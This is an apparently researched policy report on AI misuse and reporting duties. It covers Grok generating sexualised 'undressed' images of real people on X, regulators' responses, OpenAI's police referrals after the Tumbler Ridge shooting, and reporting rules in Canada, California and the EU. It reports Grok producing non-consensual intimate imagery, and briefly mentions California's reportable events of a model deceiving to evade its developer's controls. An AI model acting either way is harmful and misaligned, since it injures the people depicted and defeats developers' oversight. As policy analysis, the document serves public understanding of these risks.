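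### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account on X posted many of the results, so finding the misuse required no access to private conversations. AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women. Some of those images may have been legal. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), researchers cited by Bloomberg estimated that users were making up to 6,700 undressed images an hour.

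At the start of January, X posted a statement aimed at users, quoted in part in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026). Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026).

X limited Grok's image generator to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned unlawful images into "a premium service", but said it also proved X could move quickly, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. The restriction reduced access to the tool but kept it available to the customers who brought in revenue.

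Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Ofcom was not satisfied with X's first response, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By 15 January it had announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

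Taylor Wessing notes that the new restrictions reportedly did not cover the separate Grok assistant on X. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

The order of events suggests that outside pressure mattered. The subscriber limit followed public criticism and Ofcom's first contact, while the broader restriction followed the national blocks and the formal investigation. Regulatory pressure and bad publicity increased at the same time, so the dates do not show their separate effects. Detection was probably not the main obstacle, since the images had been public since December. Prevention also seems to have been technically possible, because competing image and video tools had safeguards that Grok's apparently lacked.

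The case also shows why changing a product can be better than pursuing its users one by one. Even at a tenth of the estimated peak rate, reviewers would have had about 16,000 images a day to examine. Blocking such requests reduces that work and protects people before anyone makes an image, but it has no consequences for users who have already made one.

### Evidence from AI companies

OpenAI's response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting also followed public pressure. Canada's AI minister met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February 2026 and complained afterwards that they had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI described its more flexible referral criteria in a letter to the minister. But the company said it had begun revising the criteria months earlier, so the pressure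 may have sped up the announcement more than the revision itself.

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that incentives will favour inaction as long as companies set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, makes a similar argument, but he worked there in 2024, before the disputed decision in June 2025. The lawsuits may produce better evidence if they reveal what executives wrote at the time.

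Staffing figures would help too, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the number of people who review misuse. According to the documents, layoffs at Meta eliminated the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Meta also ordered safety staff to limit their use of computing power because it gave priority to virtual reality and AI. An AI company faces a similar choice, since it can use the same chips to monitor conversations or to serve paying customers.

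Some evidence counts against the incentive explanation. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, even those willing to pay, though this policy also protects it from competitors who might copy its models. Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year, but this is weaker evidence because many of them may have been fake or free.

Companies also publish threat reports voluntarily. The reports risk bad publicity, but they show governments that a company is watching for misuse. OpenAI's referrals of potentially violent users risk privacy complaints and bring it no direct benefit, although it announced the total, more than 200, only after months of criticism over Tumbler Ridge.

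Companies face a harder test when a paying customer threatens outsiders and the public doesn't know. The chikungunya grant application came close to such a test, and Anthropic banned the linked accounts, apparently without public pressure. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to publish, so it can't show how often companies act this way.

### Reporting duties in Canada, the US and the EU

Governments could change these incentives by requiring companies to report misuse. So far, most new rules concern failures of AI systems or let companies decide whether to call the police.

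| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Before a parliamentary committee | Voluntary referrals of dangerous users; chatbot safety | Police; a new regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Critical incidents involving the most advanced models | State Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law, but not yet applied to high-risk systems | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities |
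| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | In force | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Police or judicial authorities |

US federal law already requires reports of child sexual exploitation, but only permits reports of threatened violence.

Canada's bill, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), addresses the Tumbler Ridge problem most directly. It would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The guidelines would be advisory, so companies would have no legal duty to report, and the bill does not require them to search for such content. But if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user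 to a crisis service with human staff.

The bill would require large chatbot companies to tell the Commission how they decide whether to notify the police, how many notifications they made and which agencies received them. They would also have to explain how they triage flags that users raise about the chatbot's own behaviour. This requirement does not cover automated flags about users, so it would not reveal how many suspected cases of misuse nobody read. Companies would also have to provide information about staffing for several safety duties, but not for decisions about police referrals.

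Much could still change. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations, including how many users a chatbot must have before the rules apply. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill may affect.

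The American state laws have a different purpose. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California gives developers 15 days to report events such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse counts if it leads to catastrophic harm, but ordinary fraud or a threat against one person would not count. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a reportable event.

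Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report incidents that directly or indirectly cause serious harm, including death. The deadline ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. An attack that police prevented would not count, because the definition does not include near misses. The duty applies to high-risk AI systems, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for those systems until December 2027 or later.

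The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to report dangerous users. Under Article 18, hosting services that become aware of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. It is less clear how this applies to a private conversation with a chatbot, or to someone who has expressed violent thoughts but may not have committed a crime.

None of these measures funds police investigations of the users companies report. Canada's bill lets the Commission charge companies for its own costs but not for the RCMP's. The Commission must consult the RCMP before issuing the referral guidelines, which would tell companies when to report but would not require the police to follow up.

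### Penalties and the cost of extra reports

Some critics expect a reporting duty to produce many weak reports. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues that companies would report ambiguous conversations to be safe, leaving police to gather the missing context. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). Takáts's crying-wolf model supports this concern when penalties are heavy and extra reports cost companies little.

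An opinion article in the Epoch Times applies a similar argument to Canada's bill, which allows penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and fines of up to 5% for offences such as disobeying the Commission's orders. But the referral guidelines are only advice, so failing to report one user does not seem enough by itself to trigger a penalty. The guidelines could still encourage over-reporting if courts used them to judge whether a company had been careless.

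A duty to report misuse could do some good even if it produced weaker reports, because companies now choose whether to refer cases. More reports might not mean weaker ones, since Italian banks filed more after inspections and the share that the authorities rated high-risk did not fall. The result would depend on the size of the penalties and on what the police could do with the additional cases.

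Suppose a new duty raised OpenAI's referrals to police from 200 to 2,000 a quarter. If police spent 20 hours on each, they would need almost 90 full-time officers instead of about nine. If OpenAI spent two hours preparing each report, it would need about nine full-time staff for all 2,000. OpenAI would decide how many reports to send, but the police would spend ten times as long on each one as OpenAI did. Without more officers, they would have to take that time from other cases or leave reports unread.

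Takáts suggests charging banks a fee per report. A similar fee for AI companies could also help pay for investigators, but it would make companies more reluctant to send useful reports. A levy based on the number of users would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't discourage weak reports. Canada could combine such a levy with mandatory human review before each referral, and require police to tell the company whether the report was useful.
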